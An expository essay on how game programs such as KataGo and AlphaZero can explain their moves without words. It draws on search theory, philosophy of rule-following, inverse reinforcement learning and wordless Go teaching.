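# Explaining play without words: what a game program's moves can tell a human

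## Games, game programs and what it means to explain a move

Computer programs play Go and chess better than any human. For a given position, such a program can produce a move, a numerical estimate of who stands better, and a *line*, which is a sequence of moves by both sides from a given position, whether played or only shown. It does not give reasons in words. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call modern chess programs "silent experts". In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had no way to correct them except by playing on.

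Human players can also explain much about a move without words. Two Go players who share no language can review a game by returning to the position before a doubtful move, putting the stone somewhere else and playing out what would have followed. A program does something that looks much the same when it returns to that position, places a different stone and shows ten more moves.

Whether a human reviewer or a program shows the line, the student sees moves without reasons and can test them by looking for a better reply. The difference, if there is one, is probably in how each chooses the line. The reviewer has watched the student play and has some guess at the thought behind the doubtful move, so the reviewer can play out a line that answers that thought, even if it contains a blunder no expert would make. The program shows the moves it calculated to be best for both sides, whoever is watching,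 so a student with a question about the blunder may get no answer.

### The two games and the tree of moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more empty territory than the other. A player captures stones by occupying every empty point next to them, and each captured stone adds a point to that player's score, as the British Go Association's *How to Play* explains. White, who moves second, usually receives about seven points in compensation.

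In chess, each player tries to attack the opposing king so that the opponent has no legal move. *Article 1* of the laws of chess from FIDE, the international chess federation, calls this checkmate, and it wins the game. Unlike most games of Go, a game of chess can end in a draw.

The game tree contains the position on the board, every position one legal move away, every position one move beyond each of those, and so on to the end of all possible games. A line is one path down the tree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts Go at roughly 250 moves per position and about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions. At 250 moves a turn, looking just four moves ahead means considering close to four billion sequences. A player therefore has to look at only some of the moves and stop well before the end of the game to judge the position reached.

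### How a program arrives at a move

Game programs have had two main parts since the 1950s, as Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. *Search* examines possible future moves before the program chooses one. *Evaluation* estimates numerically who stands better, often as a chance of winning. In minimax, the older kind of search, the program looks as far ahead as it can, evaluates the position at the end of each line of moves, and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the best move for itself.

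For a long time, people wrote the evaluation by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the chess program Stockfish evaluated a position in 2016, by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Such a score can at least be broken down into items with chess names. AlphaZero, the program the paper introduces, has no such items, and Stockfish has since switched to a neural network for its evaluation.

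A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable parameters. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns move probabilities *p* and an evaluation *v*, a single number that estimates the outcome from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities form a *policy*, which maps every position to the move, or move probabilities, that a player would choose there. Human players also have policies in this sense, although they could not write them down.

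The program learns both outputs by playing against itself, beginning with random parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so as to make the following quantity small, along with a further term that keeps the parameters themselves from growing:

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$$

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and π holds the move probabilities from the search. The first term pulls the evaluation towards *z*, and the second pulls the policy towards π. Nobody supplies a reason for any move at any stage, and the formula doesn't reward the network for having one that a human could follow.

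The search that goes with such a network, Monte Carlo tree search, does not try every move. It grows the tree one position at a time, and Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the loop (Lc0, short for Leela Chess Zero, is an open-source chess program on AlphaZero's plan). Starting from the position on the board, the program walks down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

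where *Q* is the average evaluation found so far below that move, *P* is the probability that the policy gave it, *N* is the number of times the search has already gone through it, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the same count for the position above, and *c* is a constant. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, the program has the network evaluate it, then carries the result back up the path, updating every average and adding one to every count. Then it starts again from the top. The second half of the sum is large for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as their visits pile up. A move that the policy rates poorly can still win attention, but only if its first few visits turn out well.

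When the time or the number of visits runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The *principal variation*, the line the program predicts if both sides play the moves it rates best, is read from the same tree, roughly by following the most-visited move, then the most-visited reply, and so on. A program of this type therefore has two policies, the network's raw policy and the stronger one that search produces. They often agree, and where they differ, the search has found something that the raw policy missed.

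### What the user sees

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program of the same family that also predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board. KataGo's documentation includes sample output for a position in which Black started with two extra stones, each side has made one move, and White is to play. The top candidate is Q5 (the letter gives the column, the number the row). KataGo estimates that after this move Black has about an 87 per cent chance of winning and leads by 8.2 points, and it gives a principal variation of eleven moves. The other three candidates are far from Q5, and each leaves Black with about a 94 per cent chance of winning.

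A student can learn from this that White should play Q5 and that playing elsewhere leaves White about seven percentage points worse off. The student can also find part of the reason, since the line for one of the distant moves consists of that move and a single reply, Black at Q5, which suggests that both sides want the same point. But the rest of the evidence is thin. The policy gave Q5 a probability of 89 per cent before any search, and 495 of the search's 500 visits then went to that move. The other three candidates got four visits between them. The program hardly examined what exactly goes wrong for White after those moves, because it could choose Q5 without doing so.

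Most people see these numbers through a graphical interface. KaTrain, described in *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, displays KataGo's analysis. It marks candidate moves with dots on the board, coloured by how many points each is likely to lose, and shows the principal variation when the user hovers over a dot. A separate option shows the raw policy, the moves that look best "in the absence of any 'reading'". The teacher mode of AutoGo, another Go program, lets the user compare the network's first estimate for each top move with the estimate after search.

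Chess players see much the same information in a different layout. ChessBase's *Fritz Help* describes an engine window that shows the best continuation found so far and the number of positions examined. The user can play through that continuation on a small extra board. Chess programs usually give the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, which software can convert into a chance of winning.

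### Copying a move, justifying it and explaining the choice

Someone looking at such a screen may want to play the same move next time, to know why the move is good, or to know why the program chose it. These aims are easy to confuse, and an example from outside games helps to distinguish them.

A driver follows her navigation app off the motorway and arrives on time. She could copy the app's decision tomorrow, when the side road might well be slower, because she does not know what made it right today. That evening she hears on the news that a lorry had overturned just past the exit. Now she knows why the turn was good, but not why the app chose it. The app may have had a report of the accident, or detected that phones on the motorway had stopped moving. It may also have been set to avoid tolls, in which case the accident was a coincidence. The reason matters for whether she should trust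 the app on the next clear day, since an app that avoids tolls will send her down the side road then too.

*Justifying a move* means showing that the move is good, whatever process produced it. A *faithful explanation* reports the process that produced the move. Bhaskar and colleagues joined a chess network to a language model so that the pair could put reasons into words. One outcome they wanted to avoid was that the language model would learn to reproduce the chess network's choice and then attach an explanation after the fact. Such an explanation might be sound as chess, and a player could learn from it, but it would not report how the move was produced.

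An explanation can also be faithful but of little use to a human. KataGo's code and parameters are public, so anyone with enough patience could print every number that went into its choice of a move. That record would be completely faithful, but hardly anyone would learn from it why the move is good.

Justification does not always need words. Go players learn early that a stone may not be placed where neither it nor the stones it joins would have an empty point beside them, unless it captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is therefore permanently safe, because the attacker would have to fill both and cannot legally fill either one first. The British Go Association's page shows a black group in danger, with three empty points inside it. Black needs to take the middle one, which leaves an eye on either side.

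Suppose that a beginner would rather play in a larger, emptier part of the board. This is the *tempting move*, a plausible but inferior move that a given learner is likely to prefer. The teacher lets it stand and shows the *refutation*, the reply and follow-up that show why a tempting move fails. White takes the middle point, and Black can no longer make two eyes. White then fills the points around the outside, plays on the remaining points inside, and captures the group. Next the teacher sets up a *changed position*, or counterfactual position, which is altered slightly to show which feature a move depends on. In this one, the same group has an extra eye somewhere else. White takes the middle point again, but the group survives, so Black's move in the larger area was fine. Teaching through chosen positions, moves and lines, without stating a rule, is *explanation by example*.

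A beginner who has followed both lines has a good justification for the middle point. If a program picks the same point, though, the lines don't show why. Its policy may have put nearly all its probability there before any search, after many similar shapes in self-play, or it may have favoured another move before the search found the capture. The screen could show the same stone and the same principal variation in either case. A display of the raw policy would help to tell the two cases apart, but it would not show which features of the shape the network responded to.

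Programs can already supply several of the teacher's materials on request. The common protocol for chess programs has options to display several best lines side by side and to show a move together with its refutation. *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021) lists both. KataGo can start from any arrangement of stones and bar particular moves from its search, so a user can try a changed position or ask what happens if White does not play Q5. In each case the user has to think of the question, and a beginner who does not suspect that eyes are the issue will not think to add one.

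The human reviewer can take over that part of the work because the reviewer has a *learner model*, a prediction of what a particular student would play or believe. KataGo has something close to one. With an additional network trained on human games, it can imitate players of a chosen rank, from 20 kyu (not far above a beginner) to 9 dan, and estimate how likely a typical player of that rank is to choose each move. It does not predict the moves of a particular student or what a player believes about the position.

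## What a sequence of moves can prove and what it leaves open

When a teacher plays a move and continues the line until the opponent's stones are captured, the student learns that the capture is possible. To know that it is forced, the student would also need to know that none of the opponent's other replies prevents it.

A single line of play proves a move good only if the opponent's replies in it are forced. In chess, for example, a player in check may have only one legal move, and then only one again on the next turn. In most positions the opponent could have played something else at any turn, so a proof needs an answer to every possible reply, though one good answer to each is enough.

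### How many lines a proof needs

Suppose that every position offers 10 legal moves and that the game ends six half-moves (single turns by one player) after the move in question. The opponent goes first and so has three of the six turns. A full proof must cover all 10 replies on each of those turns, with one answer to each, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 lines. The game could continue in a million (10<sup>6</sup>) ways, so the proof can skip 999 of every 1,000 continuations. A teacher who has shown one line has still shown only a thousandth of the proof.

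*Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) puts the average number of moves per position at about 3 in checkers, 10 in Othello and 35 in chess. With 35 moves per position, the same six half-moves need 42,875 lines out of about 1.8 billion. With 250 moves per position, as in Go, they need more than 15 million.

These totals are for a move that wins outright, which no other move can improve on. If the game ends in a score, finding out exactly what a position is worth takes two proofs. One shows that the player can get at least a certain score whatever the opponent does. The other shows that the opponent can hold the player to that score whatever the player does. In the example each proof takes 1,000 lines, and they have exactly one line in common, the one in which both sides follow their best play. That leaves 1,999 different end positions. Knuth and Moore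 (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, gave the minimum for any tree in which each position has *b* moves and the game lasts *d* half-moves:

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

The brackets round *d*/2 up in the first term and down in the second. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the result to Michael Levin in 1961. The two proofs share one line, the principal variation, which the formula subtracts once. A program that displays its principal variation therefore shows one of the 1,999 end positions and the moves that lead there.

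Even the 1,999 lines do not show whether any of the other nine moves would have scored more. To rule that out, the player must refute each one, and every refutation must hold against anything the player tries next. That takes another 1,000 lines per move, or 9,000 in all.

Real lines rarely reach the end of the game. When they stop at positions that a program evaluates, a proof from even the full set of lines is only as reliable as those evaluations. Monte Carlo tree search isn't designed to build such a set. KataGo spent nearly every visit on its preferred move, Q5, which is a sensible way to choose a move but proves little about the others.

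### Why experts need far fewer lines

Forcing moves probably explain much of the difference between these totals and the handful of lines in an expert's analysis. A chess player in check usually has only a few legal replies. If the opponent has two legal replies on each of three turns, the proof needs 8 lines instead of 1,000. Go has no check, but a threat to capture a large group has a similar effect. The same capture punishes nearly every reply that ignores the threat, so an analysis can show one line instead of a couple of hundred.

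In chess, playing moves A, B and C often leads to the same position as playing C, B and A, so a program needs to analyse that position only once. Using tournament programs, Plaat and colleagues found that recognising such repeats made the smallest possible search tree about four times smaller in chess at a depth of nine half-moves, and about nine times smaller in checkers at a depth of fifteen.

How many lines a proof needs depends on who is watching, because an expert can leave out any line the viewer could supply. In the Go position where Black needs the middle of three empty points, Black's stone there is proof enough for anyone who knows that two eyes make a group safe. A beginner may also have to see White attack the group and fail.

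Some proofs of the same result are also much shorter than others. Plaat and colleagues describe a position in which two replies both refute the opponent's last move. One leads to quiet play and a small advantage. The other starts a series of checks that wins the queen, and it needs far fewer lines because the opponent has so few ways out of each check. Most search programs stop at the first sufficient reply they find, so the refutation they show may be much harder for a human to verify than one they never examined. Programs cannot easily correct this, because finding the smallest proof takes too much computation at any serious depth. Several lines can share the same positions, so the size of each part of a proof depends on the other parts.

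A single line of moves can completely refute one player's plan. Suppose a student plays a tempting move and then shows on the board how they meant to continue, and the teacher beats that continuation. The refutation of the student's plan is complete because the student's side of the line was fixed. The tempting move might still be playable for someone who would have continued differently.

### Two rules behind the same games

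Even a complete proof about a position may reveal very little about how the player who found it thinks. A simple take-away game shows why.

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program goes first with 21 counters and takes one, leaving 20. From then on, it takes three when the opponent takes one, two when the opponent takes two, and one when the opponent takes three. The program takes the last counter in the fifth of these rounds.

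The program may be following the rule "leave a multiple of four", or it may be taking one on its first move and then following the rule "take four minus what the opponent took". The opponent has three choices in each of five rounds, so 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 different games are possible, and all of them fit both rules.

Those 243 games are also a complete proof that taking one from 21 wins. A student who spots the pattern can cut the proof to three lines. With four counters left, the opponent takes one, two or three, and the program takes the rest and wins. The program can likewise make each pair of moves remove four counters, reducing 8 to 4, 12 to 8, and so on up to 20. This proof justifies the opening move whether the program uses either of the two rules or neither.

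If the opponent starts by taking three, 18 counters are left. A program with the multiple-of-four rule takes two, leaving 16, which is a winning position for the program. A program with the four-minus rule takes one, leaving 17. The opponent can then take one, leaving 16 and putting the program in a losing position. If the opponent keeps taking one, the four-minus rule has the program take three every time. The pile goes from 16 to 13, 12, 9, 8, 5, 4 and 1, and the opponent takes the last counter and wins.

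One well-chosen game separated two rules that 243 games could not, but choosing a game this way works only for rules that somebody has thought of. A third program could use a lookup table that lists the multiple-of-four rule's move for every pile from 1 to 21 counters. (When the pile is already a multiple of four, the rule gives no move, so assume both programs take one counter.) No position in the table can distinguish this program from one that calculates each move. A pile of 22 would, because the table has no entry for it. If the programmer extends the table to 1,000, the student needs a pile of at least 1,001 to tell the programs apart.

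A program could also make all the same moves by searching every possible continuation to the end, without using the fact that multiples of four matter. An observer might be able to detect this from the program's speed, but not from its moves.

### Games seen, whole policy and inner process

The example separates three levels of knowledge about a player.

| Level | In the take-away game | What can still differ |
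|---|---|---|
| Games seen | Some or all of the 243 games in which the program goes first | Its moves when the opponent goes first |
| Whole policy | The program's move in every position | Whether it calculates a multiple of four, looks the move up or searches to the end |
| Inner process | The steps by which the program gets from a position to a move | Whether a human can make sense of those steps |

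Knowledge of a lower row gives the rows above it. Anyone who has the program's code can run it on every position, which yields the policy, and can then play out any game. Nothing guarantees a route in the other direction. (The four-minus rule depends on the opponent's last move as well as on the pile, so "position" has to include that move here.)

In a small game, a student can observe the program's whole policy. In take-away from 21 counters, the program can face only 58 positions, counting the last move as part of the position, and a patient student could set up all of them. In Go, a student will only ever see a tiny sample of the possible positions. But whatever the size of the game, a student who knew the whole policy would still need evidence other than moves to tell whether the program used the calculation, the table or the search.

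What goes on inside the program may not matter much in explaining why a move is good, since the multiple-of-four argument is sound regardless, but it matters a great deal in explaining why the program chose the move. Three older arguments are attempts to define exactly how much an observer can learn from behaviour. None was written about board games, so each needs some adjustment before it applies.

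### Rules and finite examples

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem of rules and examples in *Philosophical Investigations*, and Saul Kripke built an argument on Wittgenstein's remarks in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) introduces the problem with a series that begins 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", 12 comes next, but the five numbers also fit rules that give 13 next.

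Kripke's own example is addition. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that reading, the answer should have been 5.

The argument starts from the premise that a person's past answers are finite in number, and so fit both plus and quus. Kripke's next premise is that having learned a general instruction for adding doesn't settle which was meant, because an instruction consists of more signs, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way as the word "plus". Nor, on this argument, does it help to appeal to what the person *would* answer if asked. People's capacities are also finite, so some numbers are too large for them to add, and they make mistakes, so what they would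 answer does not settle what they should answer. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this excludes facts about behaviour, mental life and social life. Kripke himself called the conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to go on talking about meaning without such facts.

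Someone who finds quus absurd will probably appeal to simplicity, and David Lewis defended a version of this reply in 1983. Addition continues in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quus switches to something else, so addition is the better candidate for what a person intends. Critics answer that people simply know what they mean, without ranking hypotheses about their own past behaviour. That objection has some force against Lewis, but it does not affect a student watching a program, because the student is an outside observer with only hypotheses and moves to go on.

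Another objection, from Paul Boghossian, does carry over. He sees no obvious sense in which one mathematical function is more natural than another. Simplicity rules out bizarre candidates such as quus, which most people would reject at once, but it may leave several sensible ones. The two take-away rules, "leave a multiple of four" and "take four minus what the opponent took", are about equally short, so a student who prefers one for its simplicity might guess wrong.

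Games weaken other parts of the argument. Much of Kripke's case concerns what makes an answer correct, and in a game the rules and the result settle that. Taking one from 18 is a mistake whether the program is misapplying a good rule or faithfully applying a bad one. The sceptic's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter also doesn't apply to how a program produced its move. A physical process went through certain steps, even though what those steps mean may be open to dispute.

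The starting premise that finite examples fit more than one rule still holds, and it applies to the student as much as to the program. A student who has watched all 243 games could learn only the four-minus rule, win every game in which they move first from 21, and have no idea why they lose when they move second. More examples of the same kind would only make the student more confident. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal in teaching without words, and a teacher who suspected this mistake would have the opponent start.

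### Inferring a player's aim

Even if the rule remains uncertain, the moves might reveal what the player is trying to achieve. Ng and Russell (2000) studied the general form of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and the program learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to recover the reward.

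Even an observer who knows an optimal policy completely, down to the action in every possible situation, can't identify the reward from it. A reward can explain the behaviour only if no other action at any point would have earned more. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that gives zero for everything, because then no action can earn more than any other.

Ng and Russell added criteria for choosing among the candidate rewards, such as preferring one under which the observed behaviour does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the all-zero reward and gives the observer a usable answer, which is often all an engineer needs. But preferring a wide margin relies on an assumption about what rewards tend to be like, and the behaviour alone is also consistent with other rewards.

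An observer can learn more by changing the situation. Suppose a take-away program always wins, and its goal could be either to win or just to take the last counter. Under the normal rules, both goals lead to the same moves. To distinguish them, the observer can reverse the rules so that whoever takes the last counter loses, tell the program about the change, and let it move first from 22 counters. If its goal is to win, it should take one and leave 21, since from there it can always force the opponent to take the last counter. If its goal is to take the last counter, it should take two and leave 20, as before.

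Nobody has to run this experiment to find the main goal of a chess or Go program, because the rules define winning, and AlphaZero's training pulled its evaluation towards the result of each game. That rules out the all-zero reward. Some details of the goal can still be uncertain. A program that maximises only its chance of winning and one that also aims for a larger margin could play alike for most of a game of Go, until the first gives up points to make a won position safer.

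The remaining uncertainty is about smaller aims. A student who sees a stone placed near the edge of the board wants to know whether it is there to take territory, attack a group or help a weak one escape. Good moves often do several of these things. Knowing that the program is trying to win doesn't show which purpose the move had, because any of them could help it win. And the program, unlike the human reviewer, may not have had any of these purposes in a form that a player would recognise.

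### Separating aims from planning

Ng and Russell assumed that the player is optimal. Human players are not, and even strong programs can go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption and found that the difficulty gets worse. An observer of an imperfect player has to infer two unknowns at once, the player's goal and the planner that turns the goal into moves:

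$$\text{planner}(\text{goal}) = \text{policy}$$

The planner turns a goal into moves, and it includes all the player's skill, mistakes and biases. The argument assumes that the observer knows the player's whole policy and can predict every move. Even then, the policy does not rule out any goal, because for every goal there is a planner that ignores it and makes the observed moves anyway. Watching the player in more situations does not help, since the observer could already predict what the player would do in them.

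When an adult loses at take-away to a six-year-old, leaving 17 counters may be a bad attempt to win or an excellent attempt to lose. Most people in the room would know which. The natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore that the odd combinations of goal and skill are contrived, and that a sensible observer prefers the simplest explanation.

Most of their paper tests this reply. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together. Any pair that yields the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own description. Yet several absurd pairs are barely longer than that. One combines a planner that ignores its goal with an empty goal. Another combines a planner that always takes the most immediate reward with a goal that gives a point for making the observed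 move in each situation. Every explanation, including any explanation of the adult's play at the take-away table, also has a mirror image of nearly the same length, in which the player wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible for it.

The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than these. It has to specify how far the player falls short and in which situations, and the policy does not contain that information explicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture because they cannot prove it formally without an agreed definition of "reasonable". They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't remove the absurd pairs. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs above, but an observer could construct new absurd pairs that divide the complexity between planner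 and goal.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They think a few such assumptions, with enough data, might be sufficient to infer the rest.

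This argument is much weaker for a game program, because the rules and the training set its goal. With "win" fixed as the goal, the mirror image is ruled out, and a losing move is an error. The moves still don't identify the planner, since any planner that turns "win" into the observed moves remains a candidate, including one that would make the same moves whatever the goal was. The lookup table is such a planner. In the game with reversed rules, it would keep making its old moves, while a program that searches would adapt. Even a complete list of how a planner responds to every goal would not identify its inner process, because several processes could produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

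Shared assumptions also help less when the player is a program. Two human Go players have learned from similar teachers and made similar mistakes, so when one pushes along the edge, the other can guess why with some confidence. A program that learned by playing against itself has no such history in common with the student. The student may still guess the purpose of its moves correctly, but can't rely on a shared history as a reason to trust the guess.

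Armstrong and Mindermann end with a poker example. Alice holds a full house and calls a bet by Bob, who can beat her only with four tens. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the tens. These aims are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short algorithm for each version of Alice, and anyone who reads the code can easily tell them apart. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

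Even then, the reader relies on the names in the code being accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nothing in the algorithm guarantees that a variable labelled as the probability of winning actually represents that probability. The numbers inside a neural network have no labels, so a researcher has to work out what they represent before making the comparison.

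## Human experts who teach on the board without a common language

A student can't see a Go teacher's reasoning any more than the numbers inside a neural network. If the teacher and student share no language, the student can learn only from the teacher's moves and gestures. People do learn Go this way, at least in part, and an old name for the game means "hand talk".

Berge-Becker's *Groups on the Grid* traces "hand-chatting" (*shoutan*), a Chinese name for Go, to a fifth-century anecdote about a gentleman and a monk, whom Go Magic's *Shudan* identifies as the Buddhist scholar Zhi Dun. *The Fun Way to Lean Go*, an introduction from Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, connects the Japanese form of the name, *shudan*, with the idea that players from different countries need no words to enjoy the game.

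"Hand talk" is a name for playing, though, and a player who is trying to win has good reason to hide a plan. McEwan and Gutwin (2016), in *Chess as a Conversation*, compared online board games with ordinary talk and found that competitors avoid revealing what they mean. Hand talk becomes useful for teaching mostly after the game, when the players no longer need to hide their plans.

### How a review works

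Chess players call the review after a game a post-mortem. ChessBio's *Post-mortem in chess* describes an informal session in which the two opponents go back through the critical moments, the tactics they missed and their plans. A contributor to *Reviewing after your game* (2010), a Go forum thread, says that chess players from mediocre amateurs to world-class professionals do this.

Go professionals also review games as part of their teaching. The American Go Association's *Professionals and Masters* (2025) announced about 20 professionals and invited amateurs who would give lectures, review games and play several visitors at once at the 2025 US Go Congress. In an account from the European Go Federation, a European player who studied in China recalls playing the professional Yan An every morning. Yan An then reviewed the games "in Chinese and broken English".

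Players disagree about how often teachers use no words at all. In *Impact of AI on Pro Study and Teaching Appraoches*, another forum thread, the strong amateur Robert Jasiek says he has seen many Asian professionals teach only or almost only by example. A player called golem7 says he has never seen anyone teach by example without some explanation. They may have had different teachers, and Yan An's reviews seem to fall between these two accounts.

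The method itself is easy to follow in a small example. Suppose that a student playing Black has tried to capture a white stone with a *ladder*. Black threatens the stone, White extends it, Black threatens it again from the other side, and the chase zigzags across the board until White runs out of room at the edge. In the student's game, another white stone stood in the path near the far corner, so the fleeing stones reached it and escaped. A teacher with no words might proceed like this:

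1. The teacher takes back the whole chase, returning to the position before the student's first threat.
2. The teacher plays an alternative for Black, a looser move that hems the white stone in without touching it. Go players call this a *net*.
3. The student takes over White and tries to escape.
4. The teacher blocks the way out and captures the stone. If the student wants to try another direction, the teacher blocks that one too.
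5. The teacher restores the original position, but removes the white stone near the far corner.
6. The teacher plays the student's ladder again in this changed position, and now it captures.

Letting the student choose White's replies saves the teacher a lot of work, because the teacher has to answer only the escapes that the student thinks will work. If there are two such escapes, the teacher needs to show only two lines.

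Without the last two steps, the student would know that the net was better but might conclude that ladders are bad moves. Removing one distant stone shows what the ladder depended on. The teacher could make the lesson more exact by moving that stone one point out of the path instead of removing it. If the ladder still works, the student can see that a white stone in that corner stops the ladder only if it is in the way.

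### "The stones do the talking"

In January 2024, the forum thread *Introducing SensAI Go* (Sascha, 2024) turned into an argument about how much strong players need words. Knotwilg, an amateur with ranks of up to 4 dan on Go servers, thought that explanations in words help novices and amateurs up to roughly his own level, but that beyond some point they slow learning down. Professionals, he wrote, can look at a program's sequences, work out what they mean and use them in their own games without putting the lesson into words. He added that professionals review their games mostly by laying out sequences, and said that "words would slow them down."

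John Fairbairn, a writer on Go who also analyses language professionally, replied that these players can leave out the words because they already share so much knowledge of the game. In his account, most players in Japan, Korea and China start by playing with family and friends, and learn a great deal before they own a Go book. A professional can tell such an audience that "the hane looks good" (a hane is a move that bends around an opponent's stone), and they will spot the one he means at move 13 of a sequence nobody has played out, because they all expect the same moves.

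This shorthand can fail. Fairbairn describes the professional Kitani muttering about a certain kind of ko, a fight in which the two sides take turns recapturing a stone. This mystified his audience because the ko was still 40 moves away. Once he demonstrated the moves, nobody needed an explanation of what kind of ko it was or why it mattered.

Fairbairn also gave an example in which players share a word but not the knowledge behind it. In a commentary on a game from 1948, the great player Go Seigen called the capture of two stones a *ponnuki*. Many Western players know the word as the name for the diamond shape left after the capture of a single stone, so they would think it misapplied. According to Fairbairn, a Japanese reader hears the pop of a champagne cork in it and understands at once that the capture is a feast. Knotwilg replied that he had spotted the capturing move in the diagram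 at a glance. This is only one player's experience with one position, but it suggests that a Western amateur can acquire some of this intuition without the Japanese associations.

Jasiek rejected Knotwilg's evidence. He argued that professionals who say little to each other may still reason explicitly in their heads, and that laying out sequences is not necessarily the best way to teach just because professionals do it. When he studies a program's moves, he first looks at the sequences, then tries to state a general principle, which he writes down so he can look it up later.

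These are the informed opinions of experienced players, none of whom compared students taught with words to students taught without them. Fairbairn's explanation is the most useful of the three, though, because it predicts that a wordless review will fail when the student lacks knowledge that the teacher takes for granted.

Two players with no common language may still share everything else they need to discuss a game. They know the rules and are both trying to win. Both understand that lifting a stone off the board during a review means "suppose this had not happened", and both recognise hundreds of ordinary shapes. In the ladder example, the teacher could stop at the capture because the student could see why it settled the question. A complete beginner might not have noticed that the stone near the corner was gone.

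The teacher and student also both assume that the teacher is choosing moves to help. This assumption can change what the student learns from the same moves.

### Choosing examples, and knowing that someone chose them

A teacher explaining "even numbers" by example could offer 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, point out that a random draw of even numbers is equally likely to produce either set. But a learner who saw three twos would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A good example fits the right idea and also counts against the wrong ones.

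Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this into a theory with one equation for the teacher and one for the learner. The teacher wants the learner to arrive at a hypothesis *h*, such as a rule, and chooses an example *d* with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The term on the right is how strongly the learner would believe the correct hypothesis after seeing the example. The number α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis. When α is 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would leave the learner twice as confident. As α grows, the teacher settles on the best examples. Shafto and colleagues used 1 throughout. They prefer a teacher who is not too selective, because the teacher may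 be wrong about what the learner already believes.

The learner knows that the teacher is choosing in this way, and updates by Bayes' theorem:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

*P*(*h*) is how strongly the learner believed *h* beforehand, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner is considering. Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, work out what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. Shafto and colleagues claim only that the result describes sensible teaching and learning, not that people go through these rounds in their heads.

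In a small example from the take-away game, a student has narrowed the program's method to two rules, "leave a multiple of four" and "take four minus what the opponent took", and gives each a probability of 1/2. The teacher wants to convey the multiple-of-four rule and can show one of two games. In the first, the program starts from 21 counters. Both rules produce the same moves, so the student's belief in the multiple-of-four rule stays at 1/2. In the second, the opponent starts by taking three and the program takes two. Only the multiple-of-four rule produces that reply, so the student's belief in it rises to 1.

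With α at 1, the teacher chooses between the games in the ratio 1/2 to 1, and so shows the opponent-first game two times out of three. With α at 3, the ratio is 1/8 to 1, and the teacher shows it eight times out of nine. A teacher who chose at random would show it half the time.

In this version, it makes no difference whether the student takes the teacher's choice into account. Someone teaching the four-minus rule would face the same ratio, because the program's reply of one counter would identify that rule just as clearly. The program-first game still leaves the student at one half.

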